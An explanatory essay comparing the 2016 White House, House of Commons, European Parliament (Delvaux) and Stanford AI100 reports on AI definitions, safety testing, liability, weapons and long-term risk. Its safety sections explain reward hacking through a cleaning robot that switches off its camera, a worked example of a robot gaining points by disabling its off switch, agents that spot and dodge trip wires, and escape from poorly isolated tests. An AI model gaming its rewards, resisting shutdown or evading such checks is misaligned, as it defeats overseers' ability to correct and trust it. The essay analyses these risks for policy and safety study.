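# The 2016 White House AI reports compared with British, European and Stanford reports of the same year

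## The four documents: authors, purpose and definitions

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to get machines to do things that people need intelligence to do, such as recognising a face, translating a sentence or planning a route. Between May and October 2016, four bodies published general assessments of it: the White House under President Barack Obama, the Science and Technology Committee of the British House of Commons, the Legal Affairs Committee of the European Parliament, and a panel working for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford University. They asked how to make AI systems safe, who should pay when a system does harm, who should oversee them, and whether machines might one day escape human control. Their answers differ a good deal, partly because the bodies had different roles and partly because they meant slightly different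 things by AI.

### Who wrote them, and with what authority

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) is the main American document (hereafter the White House report). It came from the National Science and Technology Council, the executive-branch body that coordinates science policy across federal agencies. In May 2016 the council set up a Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence with members from twenty departments and agencies, including the Department of Labor and the Central Intelligence Agency. Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, co-chaired the subcommittee. John Holdren, Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, signed the report's covering letter.

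The White House science office announced four public workshops on AI and held five, in Seattle, Washington DC, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and New York. More than 2,000 people attended in person, and a public request for comments brought in 161 responses. Most of the 23 recommendations that followed concern federal agencies, which should, for example, release data for training AI systems and bring technical experts into regulatory decisions. An administration can act on much of that advice without new legislation, but its successor can drop it just as easily. Obama had 100 days left in office when the White House report appeared. Felten's subcommittee was also temporary, with a charter that ran to 31 July 2017, according to slides on the HPC User Forum website.

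The report has two companion documents. One is the research plan, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), which came out on the same day. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, who ran the intelligence agencies' research-funding arm, led the task force that wrote it. The federal government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. The plan sets seven priorities for such spending, including the safety and security of AI systems, and focuses on work that companies were unlikely to pay for.

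The second companion, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, followed in December 2016. It forecast that AI would raise productivity but that some workers would lose their jobs, with effects varying by skill, wage and place. Because the strength and speed of these effects could not be predicted, it recommended investment in AI, training, and help for workers in transition.

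The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee wrote *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), called the Commons report from here on, to scrutinise the government rather than speak for it. The committee is a select committee, a cross-party group of backbench MPs who examine the spending and decisions of one part of government. It opened the inquiry in March 2016 because it had asked ministers for a short statement of the evidence behind their AI policy and the government was unable to produce one. The MPs collected 67 written submissions, questioned 12 witnesses over two days and visited Google DeepMind, an AI company in London. The witnesses included university researchers, a Microsoft executive and a campaigner on autonomous weapons, but no ministers. Much of the report consists of their evidence, with the committee's own conclusions at the ends of the chapters.

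The British government by convention answers such a report in writing, but it need not follow the committee's recommendations. The MPs called government leadership on robotics "noticeably lacking". It is hard to imagine Felten's subcommittee being as blunt, because it worked for the government it was writing about.

Only the European text directly sought legislation. Mady Delvaux's *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016) is a draft resolution for the European Parliament to adopt. Delvaux, a Luxembourg socialist, was rapporteur for the Legal Affairs Committee, the member who prepares its position on a subject. Normally only the European Commission, the Union's executive, can propose laws, which the Parliament then amends and votes on. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Parliament ask for a proposal, and Delvaux used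 it to request a directive on civil law rules for robots. The Commission may decline if it gives its reasons. The draft grew out of a working group that the committee created in January 2015, before the Stanford panel, the Commons inquiry or Felten's subcommittee had begun.

The first panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence produced *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), here called the Stanford report, and answered to no government. The study began in 2014 with a plan to appoint a new panel every five years for at least a century. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, chaired the 17-member panel. Thirteen members worked at universities other than Stanford, and the other four worked at Microsoft Research, Rethink Robotics, the Allen Institute for AI and X, Google's sister laboratory.

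The study's standing committee asked the panel only how AI would affect life in a typical North American city by 2030. The study was limited to North America because cities around the world varied too much for one panel to cover, and its focus on city life excluded military uses. The panel wrote for the general public, industry, governments and AI researchers, and had only its members' reputations to persuade them.

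### Dates and cross-references

The American and British government reports appeared on the same day in October 2016. Delvaux's draft is dated 31 May, but some academic comparisons also date it to October, when other members' amendments to it came out.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 May 2016 | The White House announces Felten's subcommittee and a series of workshops |
| 24 May | The first workshop meets in Seattle; in London the Commons committee hears its first witnesses |
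| 31 May | Delvaux's draft |
| 1 September | Stanford announces its panel's report |
| 13 September | The Commons committee agrees its text |
| 12 October | The White House report, the research plan and the Commons report appear |
| 26 October | Amendments 1 to 132 to Delvaux's draft |
| December | The White House publishes its report on automation and the economy |
| 27 January 2017 | The Legal Affairs Committee sends an amended text to the full Parliament |
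| 16 February 2017 | The Parliament adopts the resolution |

The September announcement comes from Stanford News (2016). The later European dates come from three European Parliament documents: the list of amendments 1 to 132 (2016), the summary of the committee stage, *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017), and the resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017).

The British MPs finished their text four weeks before the White House report came out, so they could not have drawn on it. They do cite the consultation that led up to it, as a sign that other countries had begun to look at the same issues. They also list Delvaux's draft among attempts to set ethical ground rules, along with DeepMind's ethics board and a project of the engineers' association IEEE. The MPs could not tell whether the people behind these efforts were learning from one another.

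Felten's subcommittee cited the Stanford report once for its history of the field and twice as an example of an attempt to forecast AI. Delvaux wrote first, so she could not cite any of the others. Her draft mentions the United States only as one of several countries already considering or taking regulatory action on robots.

The American and British reports agree in places, though neither group copied the other's report. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two entirely separate inquiries would be, because both groups read some of the same literature, including a June 2016 paper on AI safety by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two Californian universities.

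### What they meant by AI

Three of the four groups were addressing the same technical development, the rise of machine learning. Programmers built older "expert systems" by interviewing specialists and turning their rules into code. In machine learning, as the White House report describes it, a practitioner divides past data into a training set and a test set. The practitioner then chooses a model, which is a mathematical structure with adjustable parameters, often millions of them, and an objective function, which scores each setting of those parameters. Training means adjusting the parameters until the score is high. The practitioner then uses the test set to check whether the model also works on new cases.

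Deep learning, a branch of machine learning, had produced most of the recent progress. It uses many layers of simple units. Each layer combines the outputs of the one before, so the early layers of an image recogniser pick out simple patterns and the later ones pick out combinations of them. In one well-known image-recognition contest, the best system's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015. People's error rate was about 5 percent.

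In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game with more choices per move than chess. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on a database of human experts' play, then had it play many games against itself and improve by reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its choices according to their results. The Stanford panel gave much of the credit to this second stage. The Commons committee called the match a watershed and quoted DeepMind's admission that AlphaGo could not "for the moment do anything besides play Go".

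AlphaGo is an example of what Felten's subcommittee called narrow AI, meaning systems for specific applications such as strategic games, translation, self-driving vehicles or image recognition. The White House report describes general AI as a notional future system whose behaviour would be "at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks". The subcommittee saw a wide gap between the two and thought general AI was at least decades away. A footnote explains the gap. Each narrow problem seemed to need its own methods, so nobody had been able to extend one solution to intelligent behaviour in general. The British MPs made much the same distinction, and thought a machine would need general AI, "akin to human intelligence", before it could understand the text it was translating.

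None of the groups had a definition of AI itself, as distinct from narrow or general AI, that a lawyer could use. Felten's subcommittee listed several definitions without endorsing any, and remarked that people tend to stop calling a problem AI once they know how to solve it. The MPs borrowed a description from one of their written submissions, a set of statistical tools that together form "intelligent software that specializes in a single area or task". Its wording fits AlphaGo well but excludes general AI.

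The Stanford panel, by contrast, adopted a definition by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, for whom intelligence is the quality that lets an entity "function appropriately and with foresight in its environment". On this view, a thermostat, a Go program, a human brain and even a pocket calculator all sit on one spectrum and differ in scale, speed, autonomy and generality. This is attractive as a picture of the field because it allows for gradual progress and gives the human brain no special status, but it would not help a regulator who needs to know which products a rule covers.

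Delvaux asked the Commission to define "smart autonomous robots" but did not define AI herself. She proposed four characteristics for such robots: they gain autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with their surroundings, have a physical support, adapt their behaviour to their environment and, as an optional criterion, learn by themselves. Neither "machine learning" nor AlphaGo appears in her draft. She cited commercial evidence of rapid change: robot sales grew by an average of 17 percent a year from 2010 to 2014, and patent filings tripled in a decade. Her draft opens with Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague, whereas the British MPs began with Alan Turing's question whether machines can think.

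A writer who starts from robots thinks first of a machine that moves among people and can hit them, and naturally asks who owns it, who insures it and whether it should be registered. One who starts from machine learning thinks about the data, the difficulty of explaining what a model with millions of parameters is doing, and how to test it.

All four groups discuss self-driving cars. Felten's subcommittee worried about getting enough unusual situations into the training data, since that is when accidents tend to happen. Delvaux was more concerned with whom an injured person could claim against afterward, when the car's decision may not trace back to any human's instructions. Much of the Stanford panel's discussion is about cities once the cars work well, with residents owning fewer cars and living further from their jobs.

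Definitions explain only part of this difference. Delvaux's committee handles civil law for the Parliament and would probably have focused on liability whatever definition it used. But a focus on robots does leave out some cases. The American and British reports both discuss a photo-labelling program that tagged pictures of black people as gorillas. That program had no body and caused no physical injury; the fault lay in what it had learned and how its developers had tested it. Delvaux's draft has no comparable case and mentions non-discrimination only as one item in a list of principles.

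The requirement of a physical support is also hard to reconcile with some of her own concerns. She argued that existing contract law was inadequate for machines that choose their counterparts, negotiate terms and conclude contracts, and such a machine may well be only software. Therese Comodini Cachia, a member who followed the file for another political group, wanted a wider starting point. Parltrack's *Activities of Therese Comodini Cachia* includes an amendment calling for a generally accepted definition of both "robot" and "AI", flexible enough not to hinder innovation.

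The MPs in London avoided the choice by covering robotics and AI together. They knew that most robots at the time did not use AI, but expected this to change as robots became the hardware for software that learns. Their chapter on ethics and law therefore covers both subjects, with verification, transparency and bias in the first half and driverless cars, weapons and liability later.

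## Making AI systems safe and controllable in use

The National Science and Technology Council gives the clearest definition of safety in the four documents. It says developers should release a system only if they have "justified confidence" that it is safe and controllable, so that using it creates no unacceptable risk of serious harm. A harmless system can still fail this test if nobody has evidence that it is harmless. Felten's subcommittee reasoned about fairness in the same way, saying that engineers have to prevent unintended results and be able to show that such results are unlikely.

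The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee wanted AI to work as its makers intended, without unwanted or unpredictable behaviour, whether by accident or malice. Delvaux had wider concerns, from faulty code and hackers to privacy and human dignity. The Stanford panel wrote more about trust. It expected crashes of self-driving cars, even if rarer, to attract more attention than ordinary crashes.

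### Why tests before release may not be enough

Felten's subcommittee saw a major difficulty in moving a system from the "closed world" of the laboratory to the "open world" outside, where it meets situations that its designers did not anticipate. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told one of the White House workshops that because developers cannot see into a machine-learning system well enough to predict its failures, they should write a long list of bad outcomes and build a specialised test for each. The photo-labelling program that tagged black people as gorillas had passed its developers' tests, in the sense that it labelled a high percentage of all photos correctly. That average hid a rare but offensive error, which a separate test on human faces could have exposed.

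The subcommittee's longer-term solution was for AI to mature as an engineering field. It compared much of machine learning to a craft, in which talented people work by intuition and experiment, and wanted AI developers to learn from those who build aircraft, bridges and power plants.

The British MPs heard that systems that keep learning in use are also difficult to check. Engineers check software by verification, which asks whether a system meets its specification, and by validation, which asks whether the specification is what users need. Both checks assume that the system will stay the same afterwards, but a system that keeps learning changes, so the results may go out of date. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, told the Commons committee that "no clear paths exist" for checking such systems. Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, partly blamed his own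 field, saying that researchers had pursued slightly better scores on well-defined problems and put off interpreting their algorithms.

The MPs were also concerned that AI systems could rarely give reasons for their decisions. In one game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move so unusual that commentators assumed it had malfunctioned, and then it won. Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute told the committee that nobody really knew how the program had been better than the best human player. This hardly matters in a board game, but the MPs expected similar systems in finance and medicine, where a patient may want a justification. The episode also matters for testing, though the MPs did not say so. People who knew the game very well mistook an excellent move for a fault, so expert testers could presumably also mistake a bad decision for a good one.

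Delvaux wrote less about why systems fail and more about what designers should build into them, though she shared the MPs' view that learning would make a robot partly unpredictable. Her draft for the European Parliament contains a model licence under which designers should fit obvious kill switches, make the steps of a robot's decisions traceable, and get a favourable opinion from a research ethics committee before testing a robot in a real environment. She also wanted robots to carry a model of which actions can be undone, so that a user can return to the last good state. After an accident, investigators should have access to the source code. Delvaux considered tests on real roads and in real cities essential, and asked for common European criteria for choosing the sites. Her code of conduct for engineers was voluntary, however. She also did not explain how designers could trace the decisions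 of a learning system, although the MPs were hearing at the time that researchers often could not do this.

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study panel discussed safety one field at a time. Its main concern on the roads was the human driver. Google's test cars needed no human input, but Tesla's relied on a driver to take over if something went wrong. The panel pointed out that people pay less attention as they grow confident in such a car, and so become least reliable just when they have to take over. The first fatal crash of such a car, in 2016, had made the question more pressing. The same loss of attention is a problem for any safety plan that relies on a person to watch a machine that almost always works.

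On health care, the panel leaned in the opposite direction from Felten's subcommittee. It complained that the Food and Drug Administration, the American regulator of drugs and medical devices, had been slow to approve diagnostic software. It suggested that regulators might approve new treatments sooner if they relied on reports of problems after release to guard against some risks. Regulators would then accept less certainty before release and correct errors later, which is reasonable if doctors can spot the errors but much less so otherwise.

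In the *Public Safety and Security* section of Stanford's AI100 report, the panel warned that software for predicting crimes might lead police to target people unjustly. It also thought that well-designed tools could reduce human officers' bias, and called for research to make sure that they did. Elsewhere in the report, the panel noted that American computer-crime and copyright laws left outside researchers unsure whether they could take a company's AI system apart to test it, and wanted that obstacle removed.

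### The cleaning robot

Three of the MPs visited DeepMind on 6 June 2016 and discussed safety with two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The committee's note of the meeting mentions "safe exploration" as a way to keep a system within defined constraints. A footnote refers readers to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, for an explanation. The paper came out two weeks after the visit, and Felten's subcommittee quoted its central list in full.

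The paper suited both governments because it discussed AI accidents without relying on scenarios about superintelligent machines. Public discussion had concentrated on such scenarios, which Amodei and colleagues thought were unnecessary and encouraged imprecise speculation. They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design, and illustrated five kinds of problem with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

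| Problem | What goes wrong | Example with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers the task and ignores everything else | It knocks over a vase because that is faster than going round |
| Reward hacking | The system scores well without doing what its designers wanted | It disables its camera and so sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the true objective costs too much to do often | It must treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, and can rarely ask |
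| Safe exploration | Trying out new actions can do damage | It puts a wet mop into an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Conditions in use differ from those in training | Its habits from the office are dangerous on a factory floor |

Distributional shift is close to the subcommittee's open-world problem. Both it and unsafe exploration can cause trouble even when the designers have chosen the right objective. Side effects and reward hacking come from a badly chosen objective, and a better one can be hard to write. To protect the vase, a designer might penalise the robot according to how far the room is from its starting state. But the robot would then score better by preventing every change, including those that people make. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway through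 carrying a heavy box.

Suppose a cleaning robot works in an office with ten messes and loses one point every minute for each mess its camera registers. If it clears one mess a minute, it loses 10 points in the first minute, 9 in the second and so on, 55 in all, and the office ends up clean. If it spends the first minute switching off its camera, it loses only 10 points in total, and the office stays dirty. Training favours higher-scoring behaviour, so more effective training makes the robot more likely to switch off its camera. This reward hacking is possible because the designers wanted fewer messes but measured only the messes seen. Amodei and colleagues noted that a reward function without this gap always exists in theory, but is often too complicated to use.

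In one real case, an evolutionary algorithm assigned to design a circuit that kept time instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Household robots of the period were too simple to find such solutions. The original Roomba vacuum cleaner had 512 bytes of working memory, and according to the Stanford report, the most intelligent thing it did was avoid falling down stairs.

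### Which remedies would catch it?

The robot that disables its own camera would pass verification, because it does well by the specification its designers wrote. It should fail validation, but only if the person checking it inspects the floor. Moore's long list of tests would likewise catch the problem only if someone had thought to test for a disabled camera and scored that test by inspecting the office. Testers who reuse the robot's own count of visible messes will record a perfect result. They also need separate tests for a robot that covers the mess with a cloth or hides from people who might point out new messes.

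Safety engineering would probably work best against the disabled camera. Aircraft engineers plan for sensor failures, and would treat a dead camera as a fault that stops the job and earns no points. Covering the mess with a cloth would not trigger that fault. Amodei and colleagues expected careful engineering to prevent some kinds of reward hacking and miss others. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes a similar view of software safety engineering in general, holding that parts of it apply to AI but that developers cannot rely on it alone.

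Transparency helps mostly after a system has acted. If designers followed Delvaux's draft, a log would show the command that switched off the camera, and a person could understand that more easily than how AlphaGo chose a move. But someone has to open the log, and they have no reason to when the robot's score is excellent.

A kill switch is even less useful here, because somebody must first catch the robot misbehaving. The Commons report describes a more ambitious version that would keep a system from learning to avoid or manipulate human interruptions, which DeepMind was working on with Oxford academics. This addresses a real problem, but an overseer must still notice that something is wrong. Liability, Delvaux's main subject, would give the manufacturer a motive to look for faults in advance, though a claim for damages over a dirty carpet would be weak.

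For this robot, the Stanford panel's reliance on reports after release might work fastest, since anyone can see a dirty floor and the office staff would soon complain. But if a system writes a thousand lines of code, the customer may be unable to judge them and may check only that the program runs. The remedies in the four documents offer little help with this problem, which is called scalable oversight.

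Human control was also the central issue for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves. The White House report describes a 2012 Defense Department directive that requires senior officials to approve such weapons before development and again before fielding. Felten's subcommittee recommended a single government-wide policy consistent with international humanitarian law, but remarked that "meaningful human control", a test some other states had raised, was undefined. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 told the Commons committee that a person should always specify the target. The British government had promised to keep its weapons under human control, and Article 36 wanted to know what form that control would take. The MPs set out the argument but made no recommendation on it. Delvaux's draft concerns civil uses, though it would have forbidden users to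 turn robots into weapons and applied dual-use export controls to robotics. The Stanford panel left weapons out of its report.

### What the diagnoses left out

The five problems were still being discussed in 2024, when *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* used the cleaning robot to explain accidents with AI. It also described a 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues, whose broader idea of safety includes monitoring and systemic effects.

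Amodei and colleagues suggested that reward hacking might be a deep and general problem. They expected it to become more common as agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and their surroundings grew more complex. If so, a developer needs to know how often a system cheats as well as whether it can, but the subcommittee's standard of justified confidence sets no numerical threshold. If testers catch an agent cheating in 1 percent of runs, or 100 in every 10,000, whether that is good enough depends on the job. That figure also includes only the cheating that the testers could recognise.

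Felten's subcommittee had good reason to worry about the boundary between the closed and the open world, but it pictured developers taking a system across on purpose, once they had enough evidence. A system could also cross by accident during a test. If testers ask an agent to break into a simulated computer network but have mistakenly connected the agent to the internet, it might attack a real company while following instructions that describe an exercise.

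In such a case, the harm would happen during the testing that Moore recommended. Delvaux's ethics committees might not prevent it, because they were to review tests in real environments and this environment was supposed to be artificial. An agent that had stopped learning could do the same harm, so the danger does not depend on the learning after release that worried the MPs' witnesses.

The subcommittee knew that software could attack software. In August 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had held the final of a contest for autonomous systems that find and patch security flaws, and the White House report predicted a growing role for AI in both attack and defence. But the report made that prediction in a chapter on security, where it treated such attacks as something people would use AI to do. When the subcommittee discussed safety, it thought mainly of machines acting on the physical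 world.

Neither government's report considered whether a system might judge for itself that it was in a test. Amodei and colleagues came closer when they proposed trip wires as one defence against reward hacking. A trip wire is a deliberate weakness that a well-behaved system would not exploit. They warned that a sufficiently capable agent could recognise the trip wire and avoid it while still doing harm in less obvious ways. Conversely, an agent might mistake real computers for part of an exercise.

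## The long-term risk of AI more capable than people

The long-term risk is that a system more capable than people would pursue a badly chosen goal and prevent anyone from correcting it. The cleaning robot that switches off its own camera also pursues a badly chosen goal, but somebody can switch the camera on again. In the best-known route to such a system, as Felten's subcommittee described it, people might ask a sufficiently intelligent AI to design a better one, which could then design a better one still, until machines had rapidly become far more intelligent than people. After this "intelligence explosion", people would lose control of their future and might die out. The subcommittee was far from certain that such explosive growth was possible, and thought that machine intelligence might instead keep rising gradually after passing the human level.

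A machine could resist its makers without having a will of its own. In his submission to the White House, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pointed out that an algorithm trying to maximise its future reward has an incentive to avoid interruption. The US Chamber of Commerce instead told the White House that fears of rogue AI assume machines can become sentient. Extracts from both submissions appear in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, a web page by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to keep very capable AI under control.

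Suppose a robot earns one point per task and has ten tasks ahead of it, with a 20 percent chance that someone will switch it off before it begins. On average it will earn 8 points. If it gives up one task to disable the switch first, it will earn 9. With a hundred tasks ahead, disabling the switch earns more points on average whenever the chance of being switched off is above 1 percent. Only a machine that can plan ahead would work this out, so the danger depends on how capable machines become.

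### What each group concluded

The National Science and Technology Council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It thought the possibility deserved some attention but should not be the main influence on what the government did.

The panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Nobody had built a machine with self-sustaining long-term goals, and the panel did not expect anyone to do so soon. It worried more that fear of AI might slow its development or drive it underground, and so hold back work on safety.

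That finding is modest, since the panel looked only as far as 2030. But in a passage about films and novels, it also said that superhuman robots were not on the horizon "or probably even possible". This much larger claim fits badly with the panel's own picture of intelligence as a spectrum on which the human brain has no special place. In an article on the website gotcha!, the physicist Max Tegmark called the claim controversial and said some AI researchers thought it too pessimistic. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, agreed with the panel that no threat was imminent but questioned whether its outlook was too rosy.

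Tegmark and Russell had also warned, with Stephen Hawking and another physicist, that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake ever". The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee quoted this warning near the start of its report. The MPs noted the continuing debate about when general AI might arrive and whether it was possible at all, but did not take a side.

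In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), Nick Jennings, a computer scientist on a Royal Society working group, said general AI was "an extremely long way away". Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, asked similar questions, said it deserved attention even if it was decades off, because it could transform society for good or ill. The committee used his evidence mainly to show that Britain led the world in studying such questions, which helped its case for a standing commission on AI.

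Delvaux gave the gravest warning, in the European Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016). She wrote that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". If people did not prepare, this could challenge their ability to control their own creation and perhaps to "ensure the survival of the species". The passage is a recital, an introductory clause that gives reasons for a resolution, so it does not call for any action.

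Delvaux's colleagues cut her timescale of a few decades and her references to the loss of control and the survival of the species. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the committee's amended text, says only that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "in the long-term". Parliament adopted this shorter sentence in February 2017. But the committee also added two requests that Delvaux had not made. It called for research into the possible long-term risks of AI, and considered it essential that people have control over intelligent machines "at all times", though it did not explain how people would keep control of a machine that could outthink them.

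### How far away is general AI?

Only Felten's subcommittee argued for leaving current policy alone. It claimed that general AI was at least decades away and that the right policies for the coming years were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best preparation was to tackle present risks while funding research on longer-term capabilities.

The claim about dates is hard to reconcile with the subcommittee's own evidence. The subcommittee cited a survey of AI researchers by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which half the respondents thought general AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040. Cotton-Barratt gave the MPs similar figures from several surveys.

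| Who | When general AI might arrive |
|---|---|
| Holdren and Smith, in their covering letter | "Very unlikely" in the next 20 years, so by 2036 |
| Felten's subcommittee | Not for at least decades |
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents | At least even odds by 2040, according to half of them |
| Cotton-Barratt, on the average expert | Even odds by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 percent chance in the 2020s |
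| Jennings | "An extremely long way away" |
| Delvaux | Possibly within a few decades |

The median dates in Müller and Bostrom's survey were 2022 for a 10 percent chance, 2040 for 50 percent and 2075 for 90 percent. If the chance rose steadily between 2022 and 2040, it would reach about 41 percent by 2036, which is too high to call very unlikely. "At least decades" fits the survey better, because the median date for a 50 percent chance was 24 years away.

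The subcommittee had reasons to discount the survey. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field, predicted in 1957 that a computer would outplay people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. Most forecasters in a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 expected general AI within about 20 years of their prediction. Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people who had chosen to work on AI were somewhat optimistic, though he thought they knew the technology better than outsiders did.

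This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a date. But the subcommittee also cited a study which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin flip, and Holdren and Smith's forecast looks 20 years ahead. Past optimism might justify moving the survey's dates somewhat later, but not near-certainty that nothing will happen before 2036.

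It was also unclear whether experts agreed on when general AI would arrive. The subcommittee said that private-sector experts agreed it was at least decades away, yet a footnote to the same sentence said expert estimates ranged from 2030 to centuries away. The *National AI R&D Strategic Plan*, published the same day, said there was "no general consensus", although most researchers thought general AI was decades away.

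### The milestones

Holdren and Smith's forecast has ten years left to run, so nobody can yet say whether it was right. Its reasoning, that each narrow problem seemed to need its own methods, is easier to judge. Researchers suggested three kinds of milestone when the subcommittee asked them how a government could tell that general AI was approaching.

Some researchers looked for a single method that could do the work of several. Large language models, which learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, now do this. They can translate, summarise, write software and answer questions, and many also interpret pictures. In 2016 these jobs mostly needed separate systems.

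Others were waiting for transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to a new one. The subcommittee's example was a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then learn much more quickly to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. In November 2016, a month after the White House report, Google researchers described a system trained to translate between English and Japanese and between English and Korean. It could then translate directly between Japanese and Korean without having seen any examples of that pair. Language models now write poetry in Russian and many other languages without separate training for each.

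A third group expected narrow systems to broaden gradually until one could handle a wide range of loosely defined tasks. The example was a robot that could do all routine housecleaning as well as a person, which nobody has built. Robots succeed in 12 percent of household tasks, according to Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), a summary of Stanford's annual survey of the field. Software has broadened much faster than robots, so an official watching only for the housecleaning robot would have missed most of the past decade's progress.

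The robot may also have been a poor test of general AI, because the subcommittee defined general AI by cognitive tasks. A machine could match people at mathematics, law and programming but be too clumsy to handle plates. The progress in unification and transfer removes the main reason the subcommittee gave for thinking general AI was far away, though it does not prove that general AI is close.

### Would the policies be the same either way?

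The subcommittee based three recommendations on these milestones. Under Recommendation 10, the subcommittee itself would monitor AI and report regularly to senior officials, especially about milestones. Under Recommendation 11, the government would watch progress in other countries, and under Recommendation 12, companies would warn the government if they were likely to reach a milestone soon.

A government might want this information for economic planning and defence even if it did not fear superintelligence, and the subcommittee wanted early warning of foreign advances that might require changes in American policy. But Barack Obama gave a more specific reason in an interview with *Wired*, which MIRI quoted. He thought it prudent "as a precaution" to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence developing. If people could see it coming over three or five decades, he said, a later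 generation could "figure it out". Fears of superintelligence therefore had some influence on policy, though only on a part that cost little.

The monitoring had practical weaknesses. The subcommittee's charter ran for only nine more months, so Recommendation 10 gave a job that might last decades to a temporary body. Recommendation 12 relied on companies to volunteer information, although the subcommittee foresaw that competition might make them more secretive. None of the three recommendations set out what officials should do once somebody reached a milestone. Obama's plan works only if the warning comes early enough and the people who receive it can agree on a response.

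The claim that the policies would be the same is harder to defend for more expensive precautions. Suppose a company could delay training its next model to improve security and alignment, meaning the match between what a system does and what people want from it. The delay would cost $1 billion and reduce the chance of a $100 billion accident by half a percentage point. That would save $500 million on average, which is less than the delay would cost. If the accident could instead end in human extinction, the same reduction would be worth far more than $1 billion. A delay to close a known security hole might be worth the money even without considering extinction, but a delay to prepare for systems more capable than people would be hard to justify without considering it.

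Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin who had written a book on superintelligent machines, thought that the subcommittee's low expectations had already weakened its advice. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) objected to the subcommittee's remark that many people compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing, and suggested comparing it instead to the appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He argued that because the mind has a physical basis, technology would inevitably produce brains as good as human ones and then better. He predicted that rich people would buy the most intelligent machines and use them to become richer, until ordinary people could no longer follow the most important policy discussions.

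The subcommittee had recommended transparency for state and local systems that received federal money. Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. He accepted that this could help criminals build dangerous ones, and proposed that governments search for powerful AI systems as they search for nuclear weapons. He also expected companies and armies to object that openness would make them lose their advantage.

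His argument from the physical basis of the mind shows that machines could match people, but not when, and "inevitably" is too strong. He may also have been wrong that the richest owners would gain a growing advantage over everyone else, since companies now sell access to capable models cheaply or give it away. But his example counts against the subcommittee. A duty to disclose the workings of every advanced system would be excessive if AI's effects were like those of the mobile phone, but might be too little if he was right about them.

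Cotton-Barratt advised the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee not to legislate on the long-term questions yet. He said its rules for current systems should still work after quite radical improvements in capability, because rules tend to stay in place. For example, a rule that requires a person to approve every important decision may work well until the machine's reasoning becomes too complex for that person to follow. Two governments regulating the same products in the same year could therefore write different rules, depending on how capable they expected the next systems to be.

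### Does work on present risks prepare for later ones?

The subcommittee's last claim has better support. Bostrom had recommended four research topics for long-term safety to the White House, and MIRI published them. Two of them, reward hacking and scalable oversight, are also among the five problems that Amodei and colleagues illustrated with the cleaning robot. The other two are interruptibility, which would remove a system's incentive to avoid being switched off, and value learning, in which a system infers what people want even when they do not act rationally. Researchers could begin work on any of the four with the systems of 2016.

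The research plan dealt with the more distant problems in a single paragraph. Its concern was "recursive self-improvement", in which software makes substantial changes to itself without human programmers. The NITRD plan called for four kinds of research:

- systems that monitor themselves for departures from their designers' original goals
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it
- value learning
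- sets of values that provably survive when a system modifies itself

The paragraph does not mention a budget, a deadline or an agency to do the work. However, the plan does treat research on the subject as a proper use of public money, which was new enough to please people who had worried about the risk for years. MIRI called the White House report "very promising" and highlighted the recommendation to invest in research on longer-term capabilities. MIRI also had some reason to be pleased for itself, since it had contributed to the consultation and the subcommittee had cited its research on failed AI predictions.

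Research on confinement is useful sooner than the plan implied, because even an agent no more capable than people can escape a poorly isolated test environment. The same research would help contain a much more capable system that was trying to escape.

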